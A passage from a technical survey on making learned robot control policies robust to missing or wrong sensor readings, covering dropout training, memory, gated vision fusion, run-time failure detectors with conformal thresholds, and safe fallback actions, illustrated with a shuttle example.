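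The experiment assumes that something else has already detected the failure and set the mask correctly. It also did not remove any sensor that the low-level motor controller needs. The shin and tarsus joints have no motors of their own, and Cassie's success without their four sensors suggests that the remaining sensors provided much of the same information. Losing the angle sensor on a motorised joint could instead make the motor controller itself fail, however well the policy chose its commands.

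Dropout added almost nothing to Cassie's 70-hour training time. It increased Walker's from 1 hour to 3 and added 7 hours to each of the two manipulation tasks with published training times, which had taken 13 and 25 hours without it.

### Why filling the gap failed

The zero readings on Cassie were within the joints' normal range, so a range check would have accepted them. But a shin angle changes during every step, while these readings stayed at zero. The ordinary policy was probably correcting for a position the leg wasn't in, and each correction moved the robot further from a normal stride. A frozen sensor would have much the same effect.

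Learned imputation replaces a missing reading with a value that changes over time. Peri and colleagues trained a network on a billion steps of simulated walking to predict the missing reading from the previous ten steps. On the simulated Cassie robot, this still performed much worse than dropout. The predictions were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps but deteriorated quickly after 15 to 20. The robot then struggled to balance and fell after about 250 steps.

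The researchers suspect that prediction errors compound. A small error leads to a slightly wrong action, which moves the robot into a position that the training data rarely covered, where the next prediction is worse. An observer-based virtual sensor avoids this problem if its linear model is exact, but a network's prediction error depends on which states the controller drives the plant into.

Longer histories did not solve this. On Walker, a network that used 50 past steps did about as well as one that used ten, and one with its own memory did slightly better. Training the policy and the imputation network together helped more, presumably because the policy adapted to imperfect predictions, but dropout still worked better.

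Imputation also adds no information, because it computes the missing value from readings the policy could use directly. It is mainly useful for policies that cannot be retrained, such as those that have already passed a long certification.

### Remembering past readings

Dropout works best when another working sensor overlaps with the lost one. If none does, the policy may have only past readings to use. Fan and Obst (2026) studied this case in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, using a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal. The policy acts 50 times a second and receives the puck's position, but never its speed. A tenth of a second after the shot, tracking stops for up to 400 ms. During that time, the position and a flag for whether the puck is visible both read zero.

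Most of the shots came in pairs. When tracking stopped, the two shots in a pair were at almost the same point, but they then continued towards opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory receives identical inputs at that moment, so it has to start with the same action for both. One such policy saved 90.7% of shots with continuous tracking and 33.3% with a 400 ms gap. A policy with memory saved 99.6% with continuous tracking and 96.9% with the gap. Erasing its memory just as tracking stopped reduced its save rate at 400 ms to 50.2%.

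They then trained smaller policies to imitate the one with memory.

| Policy | Saves with a 400 ms gap | Saves with a 500 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| Last ten readings (200 ms) | 86.0% | 85.6% |
| Recurrent memory, five types | 97.8–98.8% | 94.0–95.9% |
| The policy they imitated | 98.2% | 96.4% |

A window of ten readings contains nothing about the puck once the gap exceeds 200 ms. Surprisingly, this policy still saved 86%. The arm may have already started moving the right way, so its own position preserved some information about the puck.

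The simplest recurrent memory was linear, with 64 stored numbers that each fade at their own fixed rate as new information comes in. It did as well as a standard recurrent network whose memory had eight times as many parameters. A sliding puck hardly changes speed, so the memory only has to preserve what the policy received before the gap. Fan and Obst expect a linear memory to fall short when the hidden object can change course unpredictably, such as when an opponent hits it.

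A policy's memory also goes out of date. If the shuttle lost both sensors, the policy could estimate the shuttle's speed for a while from the last reading and the commands since then, until slopes made the estimate useless. The policy needs a record of those commands, and *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) recommends giving a transformer its past actions and rewards as well as observations when part of the state is hidden. However, rewards may not be available after training, and a policy trained by imitation may learn just to copy its previous action.

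A policy can also have a memory and barely use it, because the current camera image is usually enough to match the training data. *SmoLSTM* (2026) counters this in a robot policy by replacing the entire observation with an "absent" marker in 15% of steps, so that the policy can use only its memory at those steps. It also applies modality dropout, hiding each sensor separately 10% of the time.

Memory alone may not be enough to handle missing observations. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) claim that their policies keep up to 80% of peak performance when half the observations are missing, but their results show this for only one of three tasks, closing a drawer. On a plate-sliding task, success with memory fell from 95% to 9%, even though the gaps lasted only two steps on average. Without memory, it fell from 46% to 1%. Their network receives zeros for missing observations without a mask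 to mark them, which may explain part of the drop.

Some policies handle missing observations by planning several actions ahead. *Lights out* (Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent in mazes to choose a series of actions from its last observation, and the agent coped with longer blind stretches than it had practised. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a robot plans nearly the whole task at the start and revises the remaining actions as observations arrive. If observations stop, it continues with the existing plan. This is reasonable when the surroundings stay still, as in a maze or on a table, but a shuttle that did the same could not react to a person stepping onto the track.

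### Blending vision with body sensing

All these methods are harder to apply when a sensor returns wrong values, because nothing sets the mask. Walking robots often have this problem. A shiny floor can look like a trench to a depth camera, and tall grass can look like solid ground. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presented an influential early solution for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot's policy combines a terrain map from cameras or laser scanners with body sensing, such as joint angles and body speed.

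In one use of teacher-student training, the student received a deliberately unreliable map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes and large offsets in 30%, as if the robot had misjudged its own position. In the other 10%, the noise was so large that the map was useless. The student learned to match the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain.

Its central part, the belief encoder, has a memory h and a gate α:

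b′(t), h(t+1) = RNN(body readings, map features, h(t))

α = σ(gₐ(b′(t)))

b(t) = g_b(b′(t)) + α × map features

The first line combines the new readings with the memory. In the second, the network gₐ and the function σ produce α, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each map feature. The third multiplies each feature by its number and adds the result to a summary produced by another network, g_b. When α is close to 0, very little of the map passes through the gate, and the robot walks mainly by body sensing and memory. The policy learns to set the gate from how well the map agrees with what the legs encounter, without ever receiving a mask.

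To test a complete loss of vision, the researchers covered the sensors, which turned the map input into random noise, and sent ANYmal up and down two steps. The robot had climbed without touching the vertical faces of the steps when the sensors were uncovered, but now it bumped into the first step, revised its estimate of the terrain and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet, kept its balance and brought its hind legs down softly.

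The new controller degrades gracefully without an explicit switch to another controller. An earlier controller that used only body sensing gives a rough idea of how much performance could be lost. The new controller walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, compared with 0.6 m/s for the earlier one, and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas the earlier one started to fail at 20 cm.

Random noise is fairly easy to recognise because neighbouring heights are inconsistent, but a believable wrong map is harder to detect. When ANYmal approached a block of soft foam, it prepared to step on the foam as if it were solid and corrected its estimate only after its foot sank. Miki and colleagues also warn that the policy acts as if the ground continues where the map is hidden, so the robot might step off a cliff. They suggest that a future version could estimate its uncertainty explicitly and probe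 the ground with a foot.

### How much a sensor's downtime costs

Sensors can also fail and recover repeatedly, and several can fail together because they share a cable or power supply. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) models this with Markov chains that switch at random between working and failed, one for each sensor and one for each group of sensors. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working.

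In their experiments, a working sensor failed with probability 1% per step and a failed one recovered with probability 90%. For the groups, the probabilities were 55% and 90%. In the long run, the share of time that a reading is available is

0.90/(0.01 + 0.90) × 0.90/(0.55 + 0.90) = 0.989 × 0.621 ≈ 0.61

Each sensor is therefore missing about 39% of the time, almost entirely because of group failures. (The paper calls a similar figure, 60%, the effective recovery rate, but it is really the availability.)

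The researchers trained policies for four simulated robots, with and without these failures, and added a mask to the inputs. The paper counts eight types of agent but names only the seven in the table.

| Agent | Use of past observations | Returns with failing sensors |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (a plain network) | None | Largest average drop |
| GRU, LRU and LinOSS | Recurrent memory | Occasionally a little above the MLP, but often with more very poor runs |
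| Gated Transformer-XL | Attention with recurrent memory | Similar to the recurrent agents |
| UniTS | Attention to each variable separately | Poor, as it was without failures |
| Transformer | Attention to all variables over recent steps | Highest median on all four robots |

The plain network often scored highest when there were no failures, so a memory can slightly reduce performance when the current readings are sufficient. Every agent scored lower with failures.

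The transformer's success seems to contradict the air-hockey results, where a simple recurrent memory beat a window of past readings. The length of the gaps may explain much of the difference. At the failure rates in the transformer experiments, an outage lasts only 1.1 steps on average, compared with 20 steps in air hockey, so the transformer can nearly always find a recent reading in its window. The air-hockey policies also learned by imitating a capable teacher, which is easier than training a recurrent network by trial and error. Although the transformer paper describes its failures as persistent, its experiments provide little evidence about a sensor that stays broken.

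Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss of reward:

expected loss ≤ (L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)) × Σ (1 − πᵢ) hᵢ

For each sensor i, 1 − πᵢ is its downtime, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading, which determines how far the input jumps when zero replaces the reading. L_π is the most the action can change per unit change in the policy's inputs, and L_Q is the most future reward can change per unit change in the action. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the loss over future steps.

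Suppose the shuttle's wheel-speed sensor is missing 39% of the time, L_π and L_Q are both 1, and γ is 0.99. If the input is the speed itself, about 10 m/s, the limit is 100 × 0.39 × 10 = 390. If the input is the deviation from 10 m/s and averages 0.5 m/s, the limit is 19.5. A good choice of filler value can therefore lower the limit as much as a more reliable sensor would. A smaller L_π also lowers the limit, but it makes the policy less responsive, and a policy that ignored all its sensors would drive badly even though it would lose nothing when they failed.

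The result assumes that failures are independent of the plant's state, but real failures often depend on it. Vibration might disable the shuttle's wheel-speed sensor mostly at high speed, and snow can block a walking robot's vision just as the ground becomes slippery. In such cases, the average downtime understates the danger because the sensor is missing when its readings matter most. The proof also covers only policies that act on current readings, so it doesn't account for the transformer's better performance.

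Long outages don't change this limit on the average if total downtime stays the same, but they make very bad runs more likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss exceeds its expected value by no more than

C × min{√(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ)}

C is the largest possible loss in one step. The mixing time τ measures how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting condition, and it grows as failures and recoveries become rarer. With the paper's failure rates and its approximation for τ, the extra loss at 95% confidence is at most about 31C. If group failures and recoveries were both 100 times rarer, availability would still be 61%, but a group outage would last 111 steps on average, and the limit would rise to its maximum, 100C. Downtime is roughly the same in every run when outages are short, but long outages leave some runs with no downtime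 and others down almost throughout.

### Letting an adversary choose

Random dropout gives every sensor equal attention, even though a policy may depend heavily on just one. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, train for the worst case instead:

maximise over policies π the minimum over missing inputs u of V(π, u)

V is the expected total reward when input u is missing for the whole episode. The policy receives a zero for that input and an indicator that marks it as missing. Every 5,000 steps, the software tests the policy without each input in turn, then sets the probability of hiding input u in proportion to

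1 / (V(π, u) − l + ε)

where l is a lower limit on the reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With l = 0, if losing three different inputs left rewards of 900, 600 and 100, the adversary would hide them in about 9%, 13% and 78% of episodes. It keeps some randomness because always hiding the worst input could make training unstable and cause the policy to forget how to handle the others.

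Adversarial training did better than uniformly random hiding on three simulated robots, Hopper (11 inputs), Walker (17) and Ant (105). Each policy was scored by its reward after losing the input whose loss hurt it most. The advantage of adversarial training grew with the number of inputs, and on Ant the randomly trained policy failed catastrophically in the worst case.

Such a weakness would barely lower an average. If a policy with 105 inputs earned 1,000 after losing any one of 104 of them and nothing after losing the last, its average would be about 990. Hiding inputs at random also gives the policy little practice without that input, which is missing in only about 1% of episodes.

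The adversary also works poorly when no policy can compensate for a lost input. Suppose losing one of Ant's inputs always leaves a reward of 5, whatever the policy does, and losing any other leaves 1,000. The formula would devote 66% of training to the first loss. If the reward fell to l, that loss would take up practically all of training. A designer should therefore exclude losses that no policy can handle and deal with them separately.

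Testing also requires a lot of simulation. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing each of Ant's 105 inputs once takes 105,000 steps for every 5,000 steps of training. The experiments hid only one input at a time, and testing every pair would take 5,460 episodes instead of 105. For a machine with a dozen sensors, hiding whole sensors rather than single inputs would require far fewer tests.

### What dropout costs

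The main objection to dropout is that it makes a policy better on average across failures but worse when nothing has failed. The strongest evidence for this comes from a real two-armed robot. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) trained the robot by imitation on six tasks, including folding a towel and closing a zipper. The policy used cameras, motor currents and a written instruction. In the tests with vision loss, all the cameras went blank for a random 10% of the short action sequences the policy generated.

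| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Targeted dropout hides the type of input that currently receives the most attention in the network, and an additional term in the training loss rewards spreading attention evenly. Random dropout did not eliminate the reliance on vision. The dropout rate fell to zero towards the end of training, and by then the policy trained with random dropout again gave 95% of its attention to the cameras, compared with 37% for the policy trained with targeted dropout.

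The drop from 14 to 4 successes is unlikely to be chance, so badly designed dropout can ruin a policy. This doesn't show that dropout always hurts performance, since targeted dropout matched ordinary training overall. With all inputs available, however, the targeted-dropout policy never closed the zipper, while the ordinary policy closed it three times out of five. That difference could be chance or a real loss of visual precision. Targeted dropout also differed from random dropout in two ways, by choosing which input to drop and by adding a loss term, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

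The failures in that test were brief, and a lasting camera failure is harder to handle. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that even imitation methods designed for robustness recover little after complete camera failure.

No training method can restore information that neither the remaining sensors nor the memory contains. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an essential sensor can also disrupt learning, because the policy then has to choose actions without the information those actions depend on. The shuttle's policy can learn to manage without the wheel-speed sensor, but it can't learn to stop accurately at a platform after a long run without position fixes.

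A policy can learn to compensate for a missing sensor if it also receives a mask, an input that marks which readings are missing. For example, if the reward penalises overshooting a platform, the policy can learn to approach slowly when the position sensor is absent and at normal speed when it is present. Without the mask, it would have to use one compromise speed in both cases. If every sensor fails permanently, the mask indicates only that no measurements are available, so the designer needs to have chosen a safe action in advance.

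## Recognising untrustworthy inputs at run time

A mask marks missing readings but not wrong ones. A classical observer predicts each reading, so a wrong one produces a residual. An ordinary neural policy maps readings to actions but does not predict the readings, so engineers have to add a detector for wrong readings.

### Unusual, wrong or about to fail

Work on such detectors often mixes up three questions: whether the input is unlike the training data (out of distribution), whether it is wrong, and whether the policy is about to fail. Suppose the shuttle also has a forward camera that its policy uses to detect people on the track.

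| Situation | Input unusual? | Input wrong? | Policy about to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has painted a platform bright green | Yes | No | No |
| The camera has frozen on a clear track, and the track is still clear | No | Yes | Not yet |
| The brakes are worn, and the shuttle nears a platform at full speed | No | No | Yes |

A detector of unusual inputs would stop the shuttle for the paint and miss the other two problems.

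Detectors can mistake unfamiliar inputs for untrustworthy ones. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes two simulated robots closing a box whose size differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how much the scene resembled earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of those successes, even though the images were accurate.

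### What detectors measure

Many detectors address only the first question. One type compresses each input and reconstructs it with a network trained on normal data, so a large reconstruction error indicates something unfamiliar. Random network distillation works similarly with two networks. The first, g, keeps its random starting weights, and the second, f, learns to reproduce g's output on normal data. The score for an observation o is

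s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

which is small for familiar observations and usually larger for new ones.

A network can also predict the next observation, and the difference between the prediction and the actual observation gives a learned residual. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a network to predict the image features that would follow the policy's proposed actions, and a classifier trained on successful and failed runs estimates the risk of failure before the robot acts.

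Disagreement among models is another sign of unfamiliar data, and it made the plant-watering robot cautious about strange plants. Running several networks takes a lot of computing, which is one reason *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves such ensembles out of its comparison of nine scores.

A single network can instead learn to estimate its own error. If it predicts a value ẑ for a quantity z, it also outputs a log-variance ℓ, and training minimises

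½ [(z − ẑ)² e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

Setting the derivative with respect to ℓ to zero gives e^ℓ = (z − ẑ)², so the best ℓ is the log of the average squared error for inputs of that kind. If the typical error is 0.1 with a clear image and 1 with a covered camera, the network learns variances of 0.01 and 1. ℓ is not guaranteed to rise for a type of corruption that never occurred in training.

The probabilities that a policy assigns to its own actions seem to be a poor substitute. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four uncertainty measures based on them with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, was between 49% and 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

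### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which addresses the third question by checking whether successive plans agree. Many robot policies plan a series of actions, execute the first few and then plan again. If the shuttle's policy planned ten steps and executed two, the last eight steps of one plan and the first eight of the next would cover the same 0.8 s. A policy that first planned to brake in that period and now plans to accelerate is probably failing.

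Comparing single plans would cause false alarms, because these policies choose at random among equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Sentinel therefore draws many plans each time and computes a statistical distance D between the two sets over the shared steps. Its score is the running total

η = Σ D(previous plans, new plans)

and it raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold.

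This score misses a policy that steadily does the wrong thing, such as standing still. To detect such failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run, a description of the task and the elapsed time to a vision-language model, which classifies the run as normal or failing. This step took 14 s on average with GPT-4o, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for a stalled robot.

Agia reports results for the simulated box and for a real robot pushing a chair, which had ten failed and ten successful runs. A false alarm here means an alarm during a run that succeeds.

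| Detector | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Video model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

In other simulated tests, where the policy mostly failed in a steady way, plan consistency detected 44% of failures and the full system detected 93%. The chair results are encouraging but come from only 20 runs.

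Later comparisons were less favourable, but they tested only the consistency score, so they don't refute the case for combining it with a video model. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured a balanced accuracy of 88% on the chair task but 48% on sorting blocks, and 68% on average over five tasks. Liu and colleagues measured 58% with a newer policy, π₀. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found the consistency score the most accurate in 4 of 16 comparisons. But it took 1.45 s per step, compared with about 0.04 s for their own method, and usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have ended.

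Römer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the distance can jump when a policy commits to one of several good plans, as it often must when sorting or stacking. The second is that a running total grows with time, so it partly measures how long the run has lasted. If every step adds about 1 and successful runs end within 60 steps, a threshold near 60 is a legitimate way to detect failure, but it works like a timer, catching any run still going at step 70 whatever the policy is doing.

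### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually have many successful runs and few failures, so they set the threshold from successes alone. Suppose the shuttle completes 19 good trips. The engineer records the highest detector score from each trip and uses the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next good trip resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm.

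This is the simplest form of conformal prediction. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, only that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. With n calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee with a finite threshold is 1/(n + 1). Sentinel's threshold for the chair came from ten runs, so it could not guarantee a rate below 9%. A shuttle making 200 trips a day would need 199 calibration trips to keep the expected number of false alarms to one a day.

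Scores also change over the course of a task. A shuttle's might be higher during braking than in cruise, so a fixed threshold high enough for braking would be too lax for most of the trip. Several detectors therefore use a band, μ(t) + b(t), where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t and b(t) is a margin chosen so that, with the required probability, a new successful run stays below the band throughout.

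The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector whose score never changed would satisfy it without detecting any failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing failure detection would also require data from failed runs.

The larger problem is that a corrupted sensor or a new setting, which the detector is meant to catch, can break exchangeability. Römer and colleagues combined random network distillation with a measure of how scattered the policy's planned actions are. They compared an alarm that goes off only when both scores are high with one that goes off when either is, and averaged the results over the five tasks.

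| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Separate quantile at each step | 100% | 95% |

The settings they averaged over should have limited false alarms to 5.5% in the first row, but the tests included blocks of new sizes and ropes in new positions, which the guarantee does not cover. The quantiles in the second and fourth rows carry no guarantee for the whole run, because every step is another chance of a false alarm.

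Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on a real two-armed robot. When they crumpled the towel it had to fold, or gave it a green towel for wiping up a spill, a detector using thresholds from normal runs sometimes flagged nearly every success. Those successes were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Thresholds from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but those runs have to be collected first. In simulation, though, thresholds from normal runs still worked after the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm partway through.

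Detectors of unusual inputs can also be less accurate on new tasks. In the OpenVLA tests by Park and colleagues, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 76% on tasks in its training data and 64% on others.

Calibrating on deliberately disturbed runs helps to some extent. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration of *SAFE* (2025), a detector that predicts failure from a policy's internal features. On a real arm running π₀, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, since more than half the runs failed. With another policy, π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. Some of these detectors are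 therefore not yet useful as alarms at the thresholds tested.

### PROOF

ANYmal's belief encoder learned to give a bad terrain map less weight. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated two-legged robot. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradual weighting with a switch that either passes the visual features on or blocks them, and used it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a single forward depth camera.

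The teacher policy receives an exact terrain map in simulation. On slopes, stairs and rough ground, the software hides the map with probability 0.4 at the start of an episode, so the teacher learns to walk both with the map and by body sensing alone. The student receives depth images instead, which the software corrupts in bursts of 0.1 to 5 s by blanking them, adding noise or inserting false rectangles. During a burst, the student learns to copy what the teacher does without its map.

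The student estimates the teacher's map features, a log-variance for that estimate, and a gate score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the gate score towards 1 for clean images and 0 for corrupted ones. When the gate closes, the software replaces the visual features with zeros, as it did for the teacher. Scaling the features by an intermediate weight instead would have given the policy inputs that the teacher never received.

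The log-variance can rise even when the images are clean. It rose sharply when the robot jumped over a gap, because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view. A switch based on uncertainty alone might have cut off vision in mid-jump. The trained gate, by contrast, closed wrongly in only 0.4% of steps on clean obstacle courses.

The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that succeeded with strong image corruption.

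| Training | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always has its map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map sometimes hidden, no log-variance or gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Full method | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Most of the improvement came from training the policy to walk without the map. The log-variance and gate added 4 to 22 percentage points, with the largest gain when climbing stairs.

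The gate detected 97% of corrupted steps when the type of corruption had been used in training, and 76% when it was new (stripes or elliptical reflections). For the new types, ranking images by the gate's score still separated corrupted from clean ones almost perfectly, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 seems to be a bigger problem than the score itself.

On the real robot, every trial on flat ground succeeded. The next table gives the number of successes in five trials on stairs.

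| Disturbance | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Covered camera | 5 | 5 |
| Flashlight shone into the camera | 5 | 4 |
| Waving mirror | 4 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 2 |
| Blank depth image | 5 | 5 |
| Random noise | 5 | 5 |

Blurring the camera image caused five falls in ten trials, while covering the camera completely caused none. Wang and colleagues produced the blur by averaging each image with earlier ones, using a weight of 0.8. If that weight applied to the earlier images, the result lagged by about four frames, or 0.4 s at the camera's ten frames a second. At 1 m/s the robot covers 40 cm in that time, more than the 30 cm depth of a step. The blurred image would then have shown a believable staircase in the wrong place, which is harder to reject than a blank image. They did not test longer camera delays or large calibration errors, so the results provide little evidence about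 other believable errors.

### Changes during a task

Most robustness tests for robot arms alter the scene before the run begins. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) alters it partway through. Each of its 8,000 simulated cases has two versions with identical actions until the gripper nears an object. One version then continues normally, and the other has one lasting change, such as a shifted camera, image noise, new lighting or a moved target.

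The success rates of all fourteen policies tested fell after the change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. Each policy failed between 21% and 56% of the tasks it had completed without the change. Noise reduced the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, from 43.4% to 0.3%.

These results also show that unusual inputs and policy failures do not always occur together. Twelve of the fourteen policies lost less than 8 points under new lighting, a new visual theme or extra objects, although these changes visibly altered the image. Moving the target was the most damaging change for eleven policies, even though the camera still showed the scene correctly. An alarm based on how odd the image looks could easily rank these changes in the wrong order.

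Shifting the camera partway through a task was less harmful on average than starting with it shifted, probably because the robot had already made progress. For π₀.₅, success was 79.5% with the normal view, 55.3% after a mid-task shift and 51.3% with the shifted view from the start. But in 84 cases across three policies, the robot succeeded with either view throughout and failed only when the view changed mid-task. A test that introduces the fault only at the start would miss these failures.

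In a further experiment, the researchers tried to repair noisy images before a policy called X-VLA received them. They filled in blacked-out patches and smoothed the noise, either on every image or only when a simple quality check estimated too much noise or too large a patch. The table gives success rates in 300 cases.

| Image repair | Without added noise | With noise added during the task |
|---|---|---|
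| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Always | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Triggered by the quality check | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Triggered repair raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3), turning 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The difference between triggered and constant repair was 0.3 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 4.0, so the experiment does not show that detecting the noise first improves success.

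The quality check fired every time X-VLA received newly corrupted images and on only 1.4% of the others, yet a 19-point gap remained. A better detector would have made almost no difference for this fault, because the policy's ability to use repaired images limited performance.

### Drift, frozen images and shared sensors

Noise is among the easiest corruptions to detect, but slow drift is harder. Suppose the shuttle's wheel-speed reading drifts upwards by 0.01 m/s every second. The policy holds the reading at 10 m/s, so after 100 s the shuttle is really moving at 9 m/s. The reading still looks normal, and every model in an ensemble would accept it. Between plans made 0.2 s apart, the error grows by only 0.002 m/s, far less than the sensor's noise, so checking plan consistency would not detect the drift either.

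The parity relation between position and speed would expose this drift once the error had grown to about 1 m/s. A learned detector could do the same only if it received both readings over a long enough period. The scores that Xu and colleagues trained use only the two latest observations, which cover too short a period. Some detectors add up such scores over a longer window, but this doesn't help if each score is normal. Regular recalibration could make matters worse by treating the drift as normal.

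A frozen camera image also looks normal on its own. If the shuttle's camera freezes on an empty track, a detector of unusual images keeps giving the same low score. The policy keeps producing the same plan, and if that plan is to hold 10 m/s, successive plans agree perfectly. Checking plan consistency might work better on a robot arm that plans to reach and then grip, because each new plan would restart the reach and contradict the last one.

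A simple check detects a frozen camera better than a learned one does. Noise makes successive images from a working camera differ in at least a few pixels, so exact repetition indicates that the camera has frozen. The check has to allow for the camera's normal rate, since a policy that acts 50 times a second receives each image five times from a camera running at 10 frames a second. The check would still miss a delayed camera, whose images are new but out of date.

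Catching a delay requires information from another sensor. At 10 m/s, camera images taken 0.1 s apart should show the shuttle 1 m further along the track. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a learned version of this check for robot arms. It would predict the next image features from the previous observation and action, and the robot would stop or replan if the real features differed in a way that matters for the task. The prediction must start from something other than the suspect image, or an error present from the beginning could carry over into the prediction.

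Many detectors lack such independent evidence. *SAFE* uses features that the policy computes from its own inputs, and *ReAP* uses the robot's cameras. If a camera freezes on a normal scene, both receive the same false information as the policy. ReAP's forecast of an action's effects also starts from the frozen scene. A second detector using the same camera would add as little protection as the F-8's second Mach meter did.

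Giving the detector more sensors does not ensure that it uses them. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Engineers can check a detector for this one sensor at a time, as they would a policy.

### Leaving and resuming normal operation

A detector that switches control rather than ending the run also needs a rule for switching back. With a single threshold, a score hovering around it causes repeated switching. If PROOF's gate started open and had one threshold at 0.5, scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.60 would switch it four times. PROOF instead uses hysteresis, closing an open gate when the score falls below 0.5 and reopening it only at 0.8 or above, so the same scores switch it only once.

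The second threshold delays the return to vision. If the camera recovers but the score settles at 0.75, the gate stays closed and the robot walks without vision unnecessarily. The reliability tests by Wang and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.5, so they do not measure how much the second threshold helped or how long it delayed recovery.

Two thresholds also can't prevent repeated switching when the score swings widely. A loose camera cable might send the score from 0.2 to 0.9 and back several times a second. A dwell time that applies only to resuming normal operation would limit the switching.

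The fallback can also cause the swings. Suppose the shuttle's camera images blur at 10 m/s, the detector raises an alarm and the shuttle slows to 5 m/s. The images sharpen, the score recovers, the shuttle speeds up and the blur returns. A dwell time only lengthens this cycle. To avoid it, the shuttle would have to speed up in small steps and store the speed at which the images deteriorated.

Conformal thresholds don't help in deciding when to resume normal control after a fallback. They limit the chance that a normal run ever triggers an alarm, and they are calibrated on runs under normal control. Once a fallback has taken over, the robot moves differently and its scores may no longer resemble the calibration data. Setting a reliable threshold for resuming therefore requires recordings of the fallback in operation, with the sensor both working and faulty.

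## Choosing a safe action after a signal is lost

Once a detector raises an alarm, the controller needs something to do about it. The usual advice is "when in doubt, stop", and for many machines it is good advice. It depends on four premises:

1. The machine or its operator notices the loss.
2. A safe state exists.
3. The machine can reach that state with the signals it still has.
4. Reaching it is safer than continuing.

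A shuttle on an empty stretch of track meets all four conditions if its position sensor stops reporting readings. The gap in the readings is visible, a stationary shuttle harms nobody, the brakes work without a position reading, and the shuttle could overshoot a platform if it kept moving. Other machines and other signal losses fail at least one condition.

The rule for choosing a safe action helps only if the system detects the loss, and detectors miss many readings that are wrong but look normal. MCAS on the 737 MAX had no indication that its angle-of-attack reading was wrong, because it never compared that reading with the other sensor's.

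How much doubt should trigger a stop depends on what a stop costs. Let p be the probability that the signal is really lost or wrong. If continuing on a good signal does no harm, stopping is better when

p > (harm from stopping) / (harm from continuing on a bad signal)

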